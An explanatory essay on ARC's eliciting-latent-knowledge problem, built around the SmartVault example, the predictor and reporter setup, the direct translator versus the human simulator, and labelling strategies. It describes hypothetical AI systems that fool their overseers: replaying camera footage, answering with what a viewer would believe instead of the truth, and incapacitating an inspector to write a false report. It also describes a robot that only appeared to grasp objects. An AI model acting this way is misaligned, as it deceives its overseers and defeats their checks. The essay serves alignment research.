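# The diamond in the vault: whether an AI reports the true state or what an observer would believe

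## The vault, the camera and the question

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it has worked out about the world, including facts that its ordinary output omits. The name comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* using an imaginary security system that guards a diamond.

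The owner of the diamond can see it only through a camera. Suppose someone fakes the picture, and the AI system's internal model of the building includes the fake. If the owner asks whether the diamond is there, the system can report either the true state of the vault or what a person watching the camera would believe. These two answers usually match when the camera works, which makes it hard to train a system to give the first rather than the second.

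### How the SmartVault picks its actions

Christiano and colleagues call the building the SmartVault. It has a huge number of sensors and actuators (devices that move or switch things, such as locks and traps), and the right combination of these can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner doesn't know that combination, so they hand the controls to an AI system and watch the room through the camera.

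The system has two parts, a predictor and a planner. The predictor is a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries those actions out. The planner is a search procedure that runs many action sequences through the predictor and picks the one whose forecast scores best. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues picture a brute-force search that tries every sequence, and they have the SmartVault commit to all its actions before it sees any result. A real system would search more efficiently and replan as it went, but they don't think either refinement changes the basic difficulty.

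A person can follow some of the action sequences from start to finish, but many are far too complicated. Even then, the person can watch the predicted footage and judge whether the ending looks good. Nobody could watch the footage for every candidate, so the designers train another model to predict these human judgments, and the planner uses that model's scores.

This approach is appealing because the owner gets a defence that no human could have designed, and only has to recognise a good result. Its weakness is that the owner judges the observation, meaning what the sensors record, and a plan can change the observation without protecting the diamond.

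### What the predictor learns from training

The predictor is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers using examples, each made up of a stretch of footage, the actions the SmartVault took and the footage that followed. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) defines the training loss as the penalty for mismatching the training data, averaged over all the examples. The predictor's loss is high when the footage it forecasts differs from the real footage.

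Gradient descent lowers the loss. It calculates which small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, makes a small change in the opposite direction, and repeats. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), almost all training in deep learning uses small variants of this procedure. The designers' wishes for the finished network affect gradient descent only so far as the loss measures them.

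The training distribution is the range of situations that supplies the training examples. *Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning* (2018) spells out the assumption behind learning from labelled examples, which is that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. When they don't, a low loss in training is much weaker evidence about what the network will do.

The predictor's loss measures only how accurately it forecasts the camera's picture, not whether it knows where the diamond is. A predictor that correctly forecasts a faked picture therefore gets a perfect score, as it should.

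### Three variables

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, so that they can say something definite about what happens inside it. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables and their dependencies, used to compute probabilities from evidence. They grant that a real network would be much messier, but argue that a training method meant to work for any predictor should at least work for this simple one.

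A small net for the vault needs three variables: whether the diamond is present, whether anyone has tampered with the camera (changed the camera or the scene so that the picture no longer tracks the diamond), and whether the picture shows a diamond. Arrows run from the first two variables to the third because the picture depends on both. The numbers from here on are invented, except those attributed to ARC. In this example, the picture always shows a diamond if there has been tampering, and otherwise shows one exactly when the diamond is present.

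Suppose a viewer starts out thinking that the diamond has an even chance of being there and that tampering has a 1% chance, whether or not the diamond is there. If the picture shows a diamond, either the diamond is there (probability 0.5) or it is gone and the picture is a fake (probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005). The first possibility makes up 0.5 of a total of 0.505, so the viewer should now be about 99% sure that the diamond is there. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the 1% estimate for tampering.

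### Plan A and plan B

Suppose the planner has got down to two candidates. Plan A works the locks and traps against the robber. Plan B lets the robber in and feeds an old recording into the camera's output. The predictor's net gives these probabilities:

| | Camera tampered with | Picture shows a diamond | Diamond is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: guard the diamond | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Plan B: replay an old recording | 99.9% | 99.9% | 2% |

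A planner that scores plans by the camera picture gives plan A 95% and plan B 99.9%, so it picks plan B. In a thousand runs, plan A would lose the diamond 50 times, but each time the camera would show an empty pedestal and the owner could call the police. Plan B would lose it 980 times, and in about 979 of those cases the camera would still show a diamond, so the owner would see nothing wrong.

The predictor forecast the footage correctly and the planner found the plan with the best score, so no part of the system malfunctioned. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a popular essay on ARC's work, describes a cruder version in which the thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens while the AI is still in training on simulated robberies. The essay stresses that the thief hasn't outwitted anyone. Training would push even an AI that could easily stop him towards helping him, because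 the humans give good ratings to a picture of a safe diamond.

The numbers that make plan B win were made up, but there is a reason to expect a search to find plans of this kind. Guarding a real object against a competent thief always leaves some risk, whereas a recording of a safe diamond looks safe every time it plays. Christiano and colleagues give figures in an appendix that illustrate this, though they use them for a different purpose. They suppose that the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors, so the diamond looks safe 2% of the time. (They admit that 1% is far too high for random actions.) They then consider only the plans with some innocuous-looking feature, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and so help to disable the camera. Among those plans the chance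 of tampering is 49% and the diamond looks safe 50% of the time. A planner that scored plans by the camera's picture would favour the ones with that feature, even though their chance of stopping the robber is still 1%.

### Why not add more cameras?

The obvious fix is to add cameras, point them at one another so they're hard to tamper with all at once, and tell the human judges to pay closer attention. This works in the invented example. If plan B can fake a second camera's picture only half the time, both pictures show a diamond in about 51% of plan B's runs, and plan A wins easily.

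Christiano and colleagues agree that it's good to have many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them, because the defence may break down against sufficiently complex plans. After plan B, the planner goes on to consider everything else the actuators can do, and a single plan that fakes both pictures 96% of the time is enough to beat plan A again. Sending a person into the vault doesn't solve this, because for the planner's purposes, the visitor's written report is one more sensor. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the SmartVault, probably together with other AI systems, incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. Extra sensors might be enough in practice, but that would be luck with a particular system, and ARC wants training methods that work even in the worst case.

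The strength of that reply depends on whether one accepts the worst-case standard. Someone who only wants to protect one vault against their current planner could reasonably ignore the reply and buy the second camera.

ARC's other reply doesn't lean on the worst case, and it seems to me the harder one to answer.

An owner who keeps adding sensors is protecting the diamond from their own security system. The planner still scores plans on recordings, so it is in effect still searching for ways to fool the owner. The predictor, meanwhile, holds information that the owner badly needs and never receives. Christiano and colleagues call this situation unnecessarily dangerous and unstable, and it remains so even while the sensors are good enough to keep the planner from fooling the owner.

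*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* considers giving the judges a 3D model of the whole room, or hiring a good security expert to make the camera unhackable, but rejects both as too boring for ARC. The vault stands for a class of situations in which people can't be sure their information is sound, so a fix that works only for vaults doesn't solve the general problem.

People could also refuse to build systems that pick incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the risk, but they worry that such systems may turn out to be very effective, which would give somebody a strong incentive to deploy one anyway.

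### Asking the predictor

The remaining problem is to get the information out of the predictor, and there is good reason to think the predictor contains it. Under plan B, the diamond is present 2% of the time. A predictor with no tampering variable would forecast a picture of a diamond 2% of the time, but the real camera would show one 99.9% of the time, so the loss on such cases would be enormous. If the training examples include enough replays, gradient descent will change the parameters until something inside the network represents the replay. Christiano and colleagues argue more generally that a model couldn't accurately forecast what the camera shows after it stops showing the room unless the model in some sense "knew" about the tampering. Information that a model uses for its predictions but does not state in its output is called its latent knowledge.

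"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" keeps "knew" in quotation marks and says it has no formal definition of the word. Instead, it lists informal signs that a model knows the answer to a question. The question should be unambiguously about something in the world, that thing should matter to the loss, and some feature of the model's computation should reliably track it in a way that helps explain why the model's predictions are good.

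Tampering easily meets these conditions. The diamond is a slightly harder case. Once the recording is playing, the picture no longer depends on whether the diamond is there, so a predictor with nothing else to forecast could in principle stop tracking it. The argument is stronger if the diamond's absence will show up in later footage, such as when the recording runs out, or if the owner asks whether the camera shows what is happening in the room. Either way, the questions are about ordinary facts, and we can ask them without deciding whether the AI is "lying" or what it is trying to do.

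To learn these facts, the designers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in plain language. The predictor and the reporter share the computation that works out what is happening in the vault. The predictor turns the result into footage, and the reporter turns it into answers.

Suppose for now that the reporter is truthful. When asked "Is the diamond there?", it gives a probability of 95% for plan A and 2% for plan B. If the planner scores plans on that answer, it picks plan A. The owner doesn't need to understand how the replay works, or even know that there is one. If the owner asks whether the camera shows the real room, a "no" is enough to reject plan B.

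*ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, describes the core difficulty in getting truthful answers as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A reporter that translates the predictor's model into human terms is called a direct translator. A human simulator works out what a person would believe on seeing the observation, and reports that. If the person is the viewer from the three-variable net, who puts the probability of tampering at 1%, the human simulator's answers average about 94% for plan A and 99% for plan B, so the planner again chooses the recording.

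## Two reporters that agree on every label

### Earlier versions of the problem

The worry that an AI system might make its observations look better without improving what they show is older than the SmartVault. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that rewrites an agent's observations using a program the agent supplies, and asked which of four idealised agents would use it. An agent that collects rewards would, because it can make the box show the maximum reward at every step. So would an agent whose goal refers only to its observations, and an agent that scores points for predicting its next input. An agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns little about the world from a signal it wrote itself. If the reward collector expects an average reward of r without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it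 will use the box at the latest once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r). At r = 0.5, that is about 67%.

Plan B is a version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box built from locks and cables, but their agent fools only itself. They point out that the reward collector can still receive information about the world while it uses the box, so it would be worth questioning, but their setup doesn't include anyone who could question it.

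Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, added people to the problem. An AI learns the concept "strawberry on the pedestal" from examples. One person puts objects in front of a webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. The label comes at the end of a chain of causes: the strawberry, her seeing it, her judgment, and her finger on the button. The AI could learn any of these as the concept, and Yudkowsky argues that the later links fit the labels better. If she slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf, the label still matches the button press but not the object on the pedestal. An AI that learned "whatever gets the button pressed" could make a convincing plastic strawberry, or press the button itself. Yudkowsky's argument relies on mistakes like the scarf, but ARC's version doesn't require any.

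A working system then did something like this. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), trained AI systems on people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. This is good evidence that human feedback can reward a misleading view, but it isn't evidence about concealed knowledge, because nothing in the post suggests that the robot had worked out where the object was and hidden that from anyone.

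Christiano (2021), in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, gave the example closest to the vault. A model receives video of the last few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. Suppose it can predict that someone will blackmail her. The model he calls intended translates its forecast into ordinary language, so its answer includes the blackmail. The instrumental model predicts what the people who write the training answers would say, so its answer omits the blackmail if they would miss it.

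He gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental model. It fits every label, including the wrong ones, and it may be simpler, because a model that already contains people who speak the language only has to point to them, whereas a translator needs its own rules for turning the forecast into words. As an illustration, he made up sizes of a trillion bits for the model of the world, 10,000 for the translation and 1,000 for the pointer. He proposed a remedy but said that few of its details were likely to hold up, and he didn't know whether the problem was a minor special case or a core difficulty of alignment. One reader complained in the comments that he couldn't see how the two models differed. The report on the vault, published in December 2021, answers that complaint.

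### Training on easy questions

Nobody can supply reliable answers for the cases where the designers most need the reporter, but they can train it on easy cases. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI run the vault's locks and traps for a while, so that a person can tell what happened from the footage and the actions. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that the person always notices. The person answers questions about each case, and gradient descent adjusts the reporter until its answers match.

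The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly after a stronger AI takes over and the person can no longer follow what it does. This is reasonable, because the predictor must already understand the situation to forecast the footage, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer a question. Christiano and colleagues call the idea plausible on its face, but then describe a reporter that answers every easy question correctly and still fails on the hard ones.

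### How each reporter arrives at its answer

In the test case, the predictor reasons with one Bayes net and the person with another. The predictor's net can have many variables, from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a particular wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the footage so far and the planned actions, then computes the joint probabilities of all the other variables. The forecast is the part of the result that covers the later footage. If the predictor forecasts a diamond because the camera will be playing an old recording, the recording must be represented somewhere in those probabilities.

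The person's net is a different one, and its variables needn't match the predictor's. When labelling a training case, the person sees the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage, infers everything else from these, and answers using whichever variables the question is about. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a compact formula for an idealised person who does this without slips:

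HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question and ω is what the person observes. Each s is a possible course of events as the person conceives of it, and O(s) is what someone would observe if events took that course. P(s | O(s) = ω) is the probability the person gives to each s after ruling out those that don't fit the observation. The function Answer turns those probabilities into a reply. Even this idealised person can be badly wrong, because a real diamond and a good recording of one fit the same ω.

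The two reporters can share the function Answer. They differ in the probabilities that they feed into it.

The direct translator gets its probabilities from the predictor. For each variable in the person's net, it has a function that computes the value from the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person who has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may have no such variable. It may instead have one for every point in space, recording what is at that point. The translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and checks which of the person's descriptions covers that spot. If z stands for everything the predictor has inferred and T for the whole set of these functions, its reply is Answer(q, T(z)). (Finding T gets much harder if the predictor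 has nothing that lines up with "diamond", a difficulty known as ontology mismatch.)

The human simulator takes the earlier footage, the actions and the forecast footage from the predictor and discards everything else the predictor has inferred, including the recording. It then reconstructs the missing facts as the person would. Its reply is HumanAnswer(q, ω), where ω is the footage and the actions.

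Now apply both to plan B, the replayed recording. The direct translator passes on the predictor's own figure and answers 2%.

The human simulator has to predict what the person would think. The person knows that cameras can be tampered with, but clumsy tampering leaves signs and this footage has none. Suppose the person puts the chance of tampering that leaves no signs at 0.1%, and again starts at even odds that the diamond is there. (The viewer in the earlier calculation didn't distinguish skilled tampering from clumsy tampering and used 1% for both.) The same calculation now leaves the person 99.9% sure that the diamond is there, so the human simulator answers 99.9%.

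| Question about plan B, once the footage shows a diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond there? | 2% | 99.9% |
| Does the camera show the real room? | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The person's reasoning is fine, and so is the simulator's imitation of it. The 0.1% might be a good estimate for an average night at an average vault, but it's a terrible estimate for a plan that a powerful search picked because the footage looks good. The person can't tell this from the footage.

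The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two possible worlds that have the same predicted footage. The diamond is on its pedestal in the first world and gone in the second. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes for both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes for the first and no for the second.

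A human simulator therefore can never give the owner information that the owner couldn't have inferred from the footage and the actions. It can save the owner time, but so can the model the designers had already trained to predict human judgments of the footage. If training the reporter produces a human simulator, the designers have more or less built that model again.

Follow-up questions don't solve this problem, because the simulator answers them the same way. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a joking example in which a person asks such a model whether it is now completely honest. The model works out what the person is most likely to believe and answers yes.

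### Why the labels can't separate them

Here are three easy cases like those the weak AI might produce, followed by plan B. Each time, the question is whether the diamond is there, and the answer is yes or no.

| What happens | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The locks stop the robber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | No | No | No |
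| The robber takes the diamond in plain view, then tapes a photo of it over the lens | No | No | No |
| Plan B (not in the training set) | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first three rows, both reporters always agree with the person, so both have a loss of zero. Adding a million more rows of the same kind wouldn't change this. The human simulator gives the person's answer by construction, and the direct translator gives the true answer as long as the predictor has understood the case. The designers picked these cases because the person's answer is the true one, so the two reporters must agree on all of them.

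Less careful labelling would make the problem worse. If the person labelled plan B "yes" and the case went into the training set, the human simulator would match the label and the direct translator would not. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* makes the same point when it notes that predictable errors can give imitation a lower loss than honesty. Christiano and colleagues set labelling errors aside for most of their argument, because the difficulty remains without them. They observe that the human simulator is in a sense the correct account of the training data, since it simulates a person looking at footage and the labels came from such a person.

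An equal loss doesn't mean that the two reporters are equally likely. Gradient descent never lines up finished reporters and compares them. Where it ends up also depends on where it started, on the structure of the network, and on how easily it can build each reporter out of what the predictor already computes. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which one training would find, and that this is enough to make them want either a better strategy or an argument that this one is safe. The blog Cold Takes, in *AI alignment research links*, locates the heart of the problem in the possibility that answering as a human judge would is the simplest and most natural thing for an AI to learn. The argument about pointing to people who already speak the language supports that. The thought that a reporter could just put the predictor's existing understanding into words supports the opposite.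 Neither is worth much as a forecast, since the first rests on invented sizes and the second on a feeling about what is natural. The argument from equal loss is much firmer, but it establishes less: labels of this kind don't settle the matter, so something else will. (A proof from 2026 gives a formal version of the claim that judging answers alone can't guarantee honesty.)

If that other factor favours the human simulator, the planner picks plan B, as it did with the viewer who put the chance of tampering at 1%. This person puts it at 0.1%, so the average scores are about 94.9% for plan A and 99.8% for plan B, almost the same as when the planner scored plans on the picture alone.

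So the incentive to tamper returns, and the owner is arguably worse off, since they now have a reporter telling them that the diamond is safe. They would have had no warning, because a human simulator passes every test that the designers can mark correctly. It starts to give wrong answers only when the planner finds plans good enough to fool the person, and by then the person can't mark the answers correctly.

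The argument depends little on the predictor using a Bayes net. It needs a predictor that has inferred more than the footage shows and a reporter that could ignore the extra information. Christiano and colleagues say they have tried several other simple pictures of how a predictor might work and found similar counterexamples in all of them. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* mentions one, a predictor that makes deductions from premises generated by a neural network.

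### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues use a game as their research method, and the exchange so far is one round of it. A builder proposes a strategy for training an honest reporter. A breaker replies with a test case, which describes a possible world where the strategy might fail. The builder says which reporter they hope training would find in that world, and the breaker describes a bad one that training could find instead. The builder may then object that the breaker's story contradicts itself, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If the objection holds, the breaker has to find a new test case; otherwise, the builder has to propose a new strategy.

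In the round just played, the builder proposed training on questions that people can answer confidently. The breaker supposed that the predictor and the person reason with different Bayes nets. The builder hoped for the direct translator, the breaker described the human simulator, and the builder had no good objection.

Most moves are rougher than this. The builder usually starts with a loose idea that covers many strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat them all at once. The builder has to fill in the details only if that proves difficult. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because they expect they could formalise it if asked. If a vague counterexample turns out to be hard to make precise, the researchers take that as a sign that they trusted their intuitions too much.

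*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a very general move for the breaker, based on the idea that you "get what you train for". The breaker imagines a model that chooses its outputs to minimize whatever loss the builder proposes, then looks for a case in which the output with the lowest loss isn't the honest answer. The builder has to explain either why training wouldn't produce such a model or why the strategy works even if it does.

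The system with the reporter must also take about as much computation to train as the system without it, run about as fast, and do about as well at its original task. Without these limits, the builder could propose that a large team spend a century studying the predictor before anyone asks it a question. That might work, but in the meantime someone else would have started using a SmartVault without a reporter.

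One counterexample is enough to defeat a proposal, however unlikely it is, as long as it's consistent and physically possible. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lets the breaker propose a vault where, after the tampering, nothing anyone does can reveal that something is wrong. The camera and actuators may no longer be connected to the world, only to a simulation that people find convincing.

Engineers don't normally design for every possible world, but Christiano and colleagues hold training strategies to that standard. They fear that a strategy that works for AI systems at about the human level may stop working soon afterwards, and that if progress is fast there could be too little time to develop another. Any method that depends on the AI being unable to outsmart people has this weakness. Christiano and colleagues also expect that there may be little warning. The human simulator, for example,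 answers correctly until it meets a case where a human observer would be mistaken.

They also have practical reasons. They can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. In 2021 they also thought existing models were too weak to show some of the failures in an experiment. They suspect a solution for the worst case might even be easier to find than one that works in practice, because they can work with very simple examples and don't have to wait for results.

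Many machine learning researchers distrust this sort of theory because there seems to be nothing to check it against. Christiano and colleagues say they share many of these concerns. But they argue that the game provides a check, because people can usually agree on whether a counterexample defeats a strategy, even if they disagree about what honesty or knowledge is in general. That seems right, at least for the two tables above, which are simple enough that anyone can verify the tie.

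The game can't show how likely anything is. According to Christiano and colleagues, people who are optimistic about alignment tend to think either that honest answers will be easy to get even from extremely capable systems, perhaps through the same strategy that the human simulator defeats, or that weaker systems, whose work people can check piece by piece, will get us to a safer position before the problem arises. Nobody they had spoken to thought it would be fine to have the problem and never fix it. Their example of that situation is a factory that AI systems are building in Tanzania, which is so complicated that no human can tell whether it will produce drones designed to kill everyone.

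This is a good argument for caring about the problem, but someone who expects honest answers to come easily can accept every counterexample without changing their mind, because they claimed only that the training strategy probably won't fail. It would probably take experiments to persuade them. *Prizes for ELK proposals* concedes that situations like these may or may not come up in practice. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

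### What counts as a failure

The breaker could win easily by asking the reporter something vague, or something the predictor could not have found out. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the breaker to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong.

They think a model understands words if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. A human simulator passes this test almost automatically, because it couldn't reproduce the person's answers about diamonds across all those training cases, and in new ones, without a good model of how the person uses the word.

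It seems harder to establish whether the model knows that its answer is wrong, and people have doubted whether "know" is the right word for a network. Christiano and colleagues leave the decision to human judgment, but they describe the clearest cases, in which the model correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while claiming that the event didn't happen. One of their criteria compares how well the model's prediction does in the actual world with how well it would have done if the reporter's answer had been true.

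That comparison gives a very clear result for plan B when the question is whether the camera shows the real room. The human simulator's answer is that it almost certainly does. But a working camera would show a diamond only 2% of the time, because that is how often the diamond is there. A common penalty for a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The predictor gave a 99.9% chance of a diamond in the picture, so its average penalty is about 0.008 with the recording playing. With a working camera, it would be about 6.8, more than 800 times as high. The forecast is good only because the human simulator's answer is false. The owner wants what the predictor has here, even if someone would rather not call it knowledge.

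The requirement that the answer be unambiguously wrong narrows the problem most. In the comments under *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano gives the example of a model that says "No one entered the datacenter" when somebody entered, took control of the surveillance logs and erased every trace of the visit. A commenter replied that the same sentence could be reasonable if the only visitor was an employee with a pass, since a person asking about a break-in means an unauthorised visitor. Both have a point, but the breaker may use only Christiano's intruder as a counterexample, because whether the answer is wrong in the employee's case depends on what "no one" means.

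The report on the vault uses several borderline cases to show where the limits are. Suppose an AI describes the world as fields that change from moment to moment, and someone asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, even though nothing in its own description stays the same. But if somebody swapped the chair at 7:05 for one chosen to look identical, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even if the swap used a technique the person has never heard of.

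In a stranger case, an AI knows about viruses but answers questions from people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes the flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation they have for such a pattern, the AI should say that miasma was present, because they use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests, it should not. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't accept either story as a decisive counterexample, because the theory of miasma isn't good enough to settle what the right answer would be.

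A reporter that passed their test could therefore still mislead people about many things, including anything they have no concept of. Christiano and colleagues think there's a good chance this would be acceptable. They hope AI systems can keep people safe while people take their time over the difficult questions. Safety in this sense shouldn't depend on borderline cases, because if it has become ambiguous whether the people on camera are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

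## Whether better labels can tell the two apart

If the designers could find cases where the footage would fool a viewer but somebody still knows what happened, a reporter that imitated the viewer would get those cases wrong. The human simulator would then score worse than the direct translator, and training would push towards the translator. Christiano and colleagues try three ways of producing labels for such cases. Each defeats the previous bad reporter, but the breaker then finds a new one.

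### Putting a person at the controls

The person who did the tampering is an obvious source of knowledge about what the footage doesn't show. A trusted operator runs the vault's locks and traps, tries to fool other people watching the footage, and then labels the result. The operator knows what happened because they chose the actions that caused it.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator finds flaws 7, 9 and 42 and plans an attack using flaw 9. An observer who suspects tampering thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that imitates the observer will contradict the operator's label. If the observer's three flaws were drawn at random from the 100, they would include the right one only 3% of the time, so over 1,000 such attacks the imitator would get about 970 labels wrong.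 The direct translator would get the label right whenever the predictor had detected the tampering.

The breaker replies that the operator and the observer still think in the same terms, so the observer could follow the plan if the operator explained it. A reporter could therefore check all 100 flaws, as a very patient observer would, notice that the actions exploit flaw 9, and report tampering. This reporter still takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and still reasons only with human concepts, but its answers now match the operator's labels.

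The bad reporter can't do this perfectly, so it makes the best inference it can. For example, an operator could encrypt a message that might take an observer an absurdly long time to decipher. Christiano and colleagues argue that the best inference is good enough, because the predictor must have identified the flaw to forecast a clean picture, and if the predictor could find it, so could the reporter. When the predictor misses the trick, the direct translator gives a wrong answer too. They admit that this argument skips over some subtleties. An obvious one is how much work the reporter would have to do.

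The difference appears once a superhuman AI runs the vault. Suppose its plan relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows, which lets it corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The bad reporter checks for the 100 flaws, finds none and says the camera is fine, while the direct translator reports the tampering.

Even a reporter trained on operators' labels might answer as if the operator didn't know about a trick that the observer missed. A human operator who hit on this sequence of actions would probably have done so by accident, and would be as surprised as anyone watching. Christiano and colleagues concede that an accident isn't the most likely explanation for such an unlikely sequence. (A better one might be that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI has taken over.) Still, nothing so improbable appeared in the reporter's training,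 and it could easily go on answering as a baffled human would.

### Teaching the labellers more

If people don't understand transistors well enough, AI assistants could teach them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for everything people do to improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment, and they imagine assistants that speed it up. A better-informed operator could then carry out the transistor attack on purpose and label it correctly, creating an example that a reporter limited to the old human concepts would get wrong.

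The assistants might mislead people too, so researchers have proposed training methods that let people check the assistants' work. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones for AI helpers, which split them further until a person can check each piece directly. Both proposals are incomplete and may fail. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the methods work, and that the assistants honestly explain as much as their abilities and resources allow.

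Christiano and colleagues still find a counterexample, because gradient descent may learn things with less computation than science needs to explain them. Gradient descent makes changes whether or not anyone could say what they mean, while science in the broad sense moves by steps that people understand, so we have no particular reason to expect the two to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful AlphaFold might take much less computation than training a model that could break down and explain why a given protein folds as it does.

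This matters because the rules of the game allow a solution to use only a little more computation than the original training, and ideally the extra should grow more slowly than the original amount. Suppose training the predictor takes 1,000 units of computation, the designers can use 50 more, and explaining everything the predictor knows would take 5,000. The assistants will have explained only part of it when the 50 units run out. The new bad reporter uses the best picture of the world that people can reach within those 50 units. It answers every training question correctly, as far as people and their assistants can tell, but it misses any tampering that relies on the rest of what the predictor knows.

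The table gives four kinds of tampering and whether each reporter would report them.

| How the tampering works | Direct translator | Imitates the observer | Uses all existing human concepts | Uses all that assistants could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo taped over the lens in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software flaw 9 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An effect that assistants can explain within the budget | Yes | No | No | Yes |
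| An effect that nobody can explain within the budget | Yes | No | No | No |

Each improvement in labelling adds a case to the training set and rules out one more bad reporter. But nobody can label the last case, so better labels can't rule out a reporter that is wrong only there.

How worrying this is depends on whether the last row contains anything, and Christiano and colleagues claim only that it plausibly does. They allow that the builder might still win by showing that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn, but they don't see how to argue this. How worrying it is also depends on the budget. In the invented example, an owner willing to pay six times as much could fill in the last row and have a vault they could trust. The worry is that somebody else would buy the cheap vault, which has more to do with competition between developers than with what people can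 understand.

### Adopting the model that predicts best

If gradient descent finds useful ideas more cheaply than science does, people could try to take their ideas from a similar search. The method is called imitative generalization. It considers possible changes to people's picture of the world, learns to predict what forecasts a person with AI assistants would make after accepting each change, and searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts. It also penalises changes that people find improbable. Using z for a candidate change, x for a situation and y for what happened next, a simple version picks the z that makes this sum as large as possible:

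log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is the probability people assign to the change being right. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would assign to the actual outcome if they accepted the change. The sum runs over all the training examples.

Suppose z describes the strange fact about transistors. If people give it a probability of one in 1,000, the first term is about −6.9 (using natural logarithms). But if accepting the fact raises the probability they give to what actually happened from 50% to 90% in each of 1,000 clips, it raises the second term by about 588. This gain far outweighs the penalty, so the search will select this change over leaving people's beliefs as they are. An operator who has accepted the fact can then exploit the effect and label the result, whether or not science could have found the fact within the budget.

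Christiano and colleagues consider this even more speculative than debate or amplification. They again assume that it works, and again find a problem.

The designers would like the search to add some physics and leave words like "diamond" and "robber" alone, but the sum rewards only good forecasts of the footage. The best network of variables for forecasting may have no variable for a diamond. It could also keep the variable but change the variable's meaning, which is just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. People could then forecast the footage extremely well and have no idea how to label whether the diamond is there. This problem is called ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats as making up the world.

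A change in physics is the standard example. People might think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI's model contains only atoms, or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues like these examples for their simplicity but don't think they're very likely. If one did occur, it might be among the easier cases, because science could be unusually good at working out how the new physics produces the old objects.

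They also give an exact example of the mismatch, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change according to fixed rules. The inhabitants see only counts of live cells. They have learned to recognise a few kinds of object, including one of size five that moves diagonally, and they call anything confusing "active" or "stable". The AI's model has cells and rules but no objects. An inhabitant's question about whether the diagonal mover is at a certain place still has a right answer, because the object is a particular pattern of live cells. To answer it, the direct translator needs to know that pattern, while the human simulator only needs to know what an inhabitant would conclude from the counts.

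The mismatch could also go the other way. An AI might forecast society using strange principles about how ideas spread, with no variable for what any particular person wants or believes. Those principles would have implications for individuals, and the AI might predict very well what each person will say, but someone would still have to work out how to translate the principles into what that person wants or believes.

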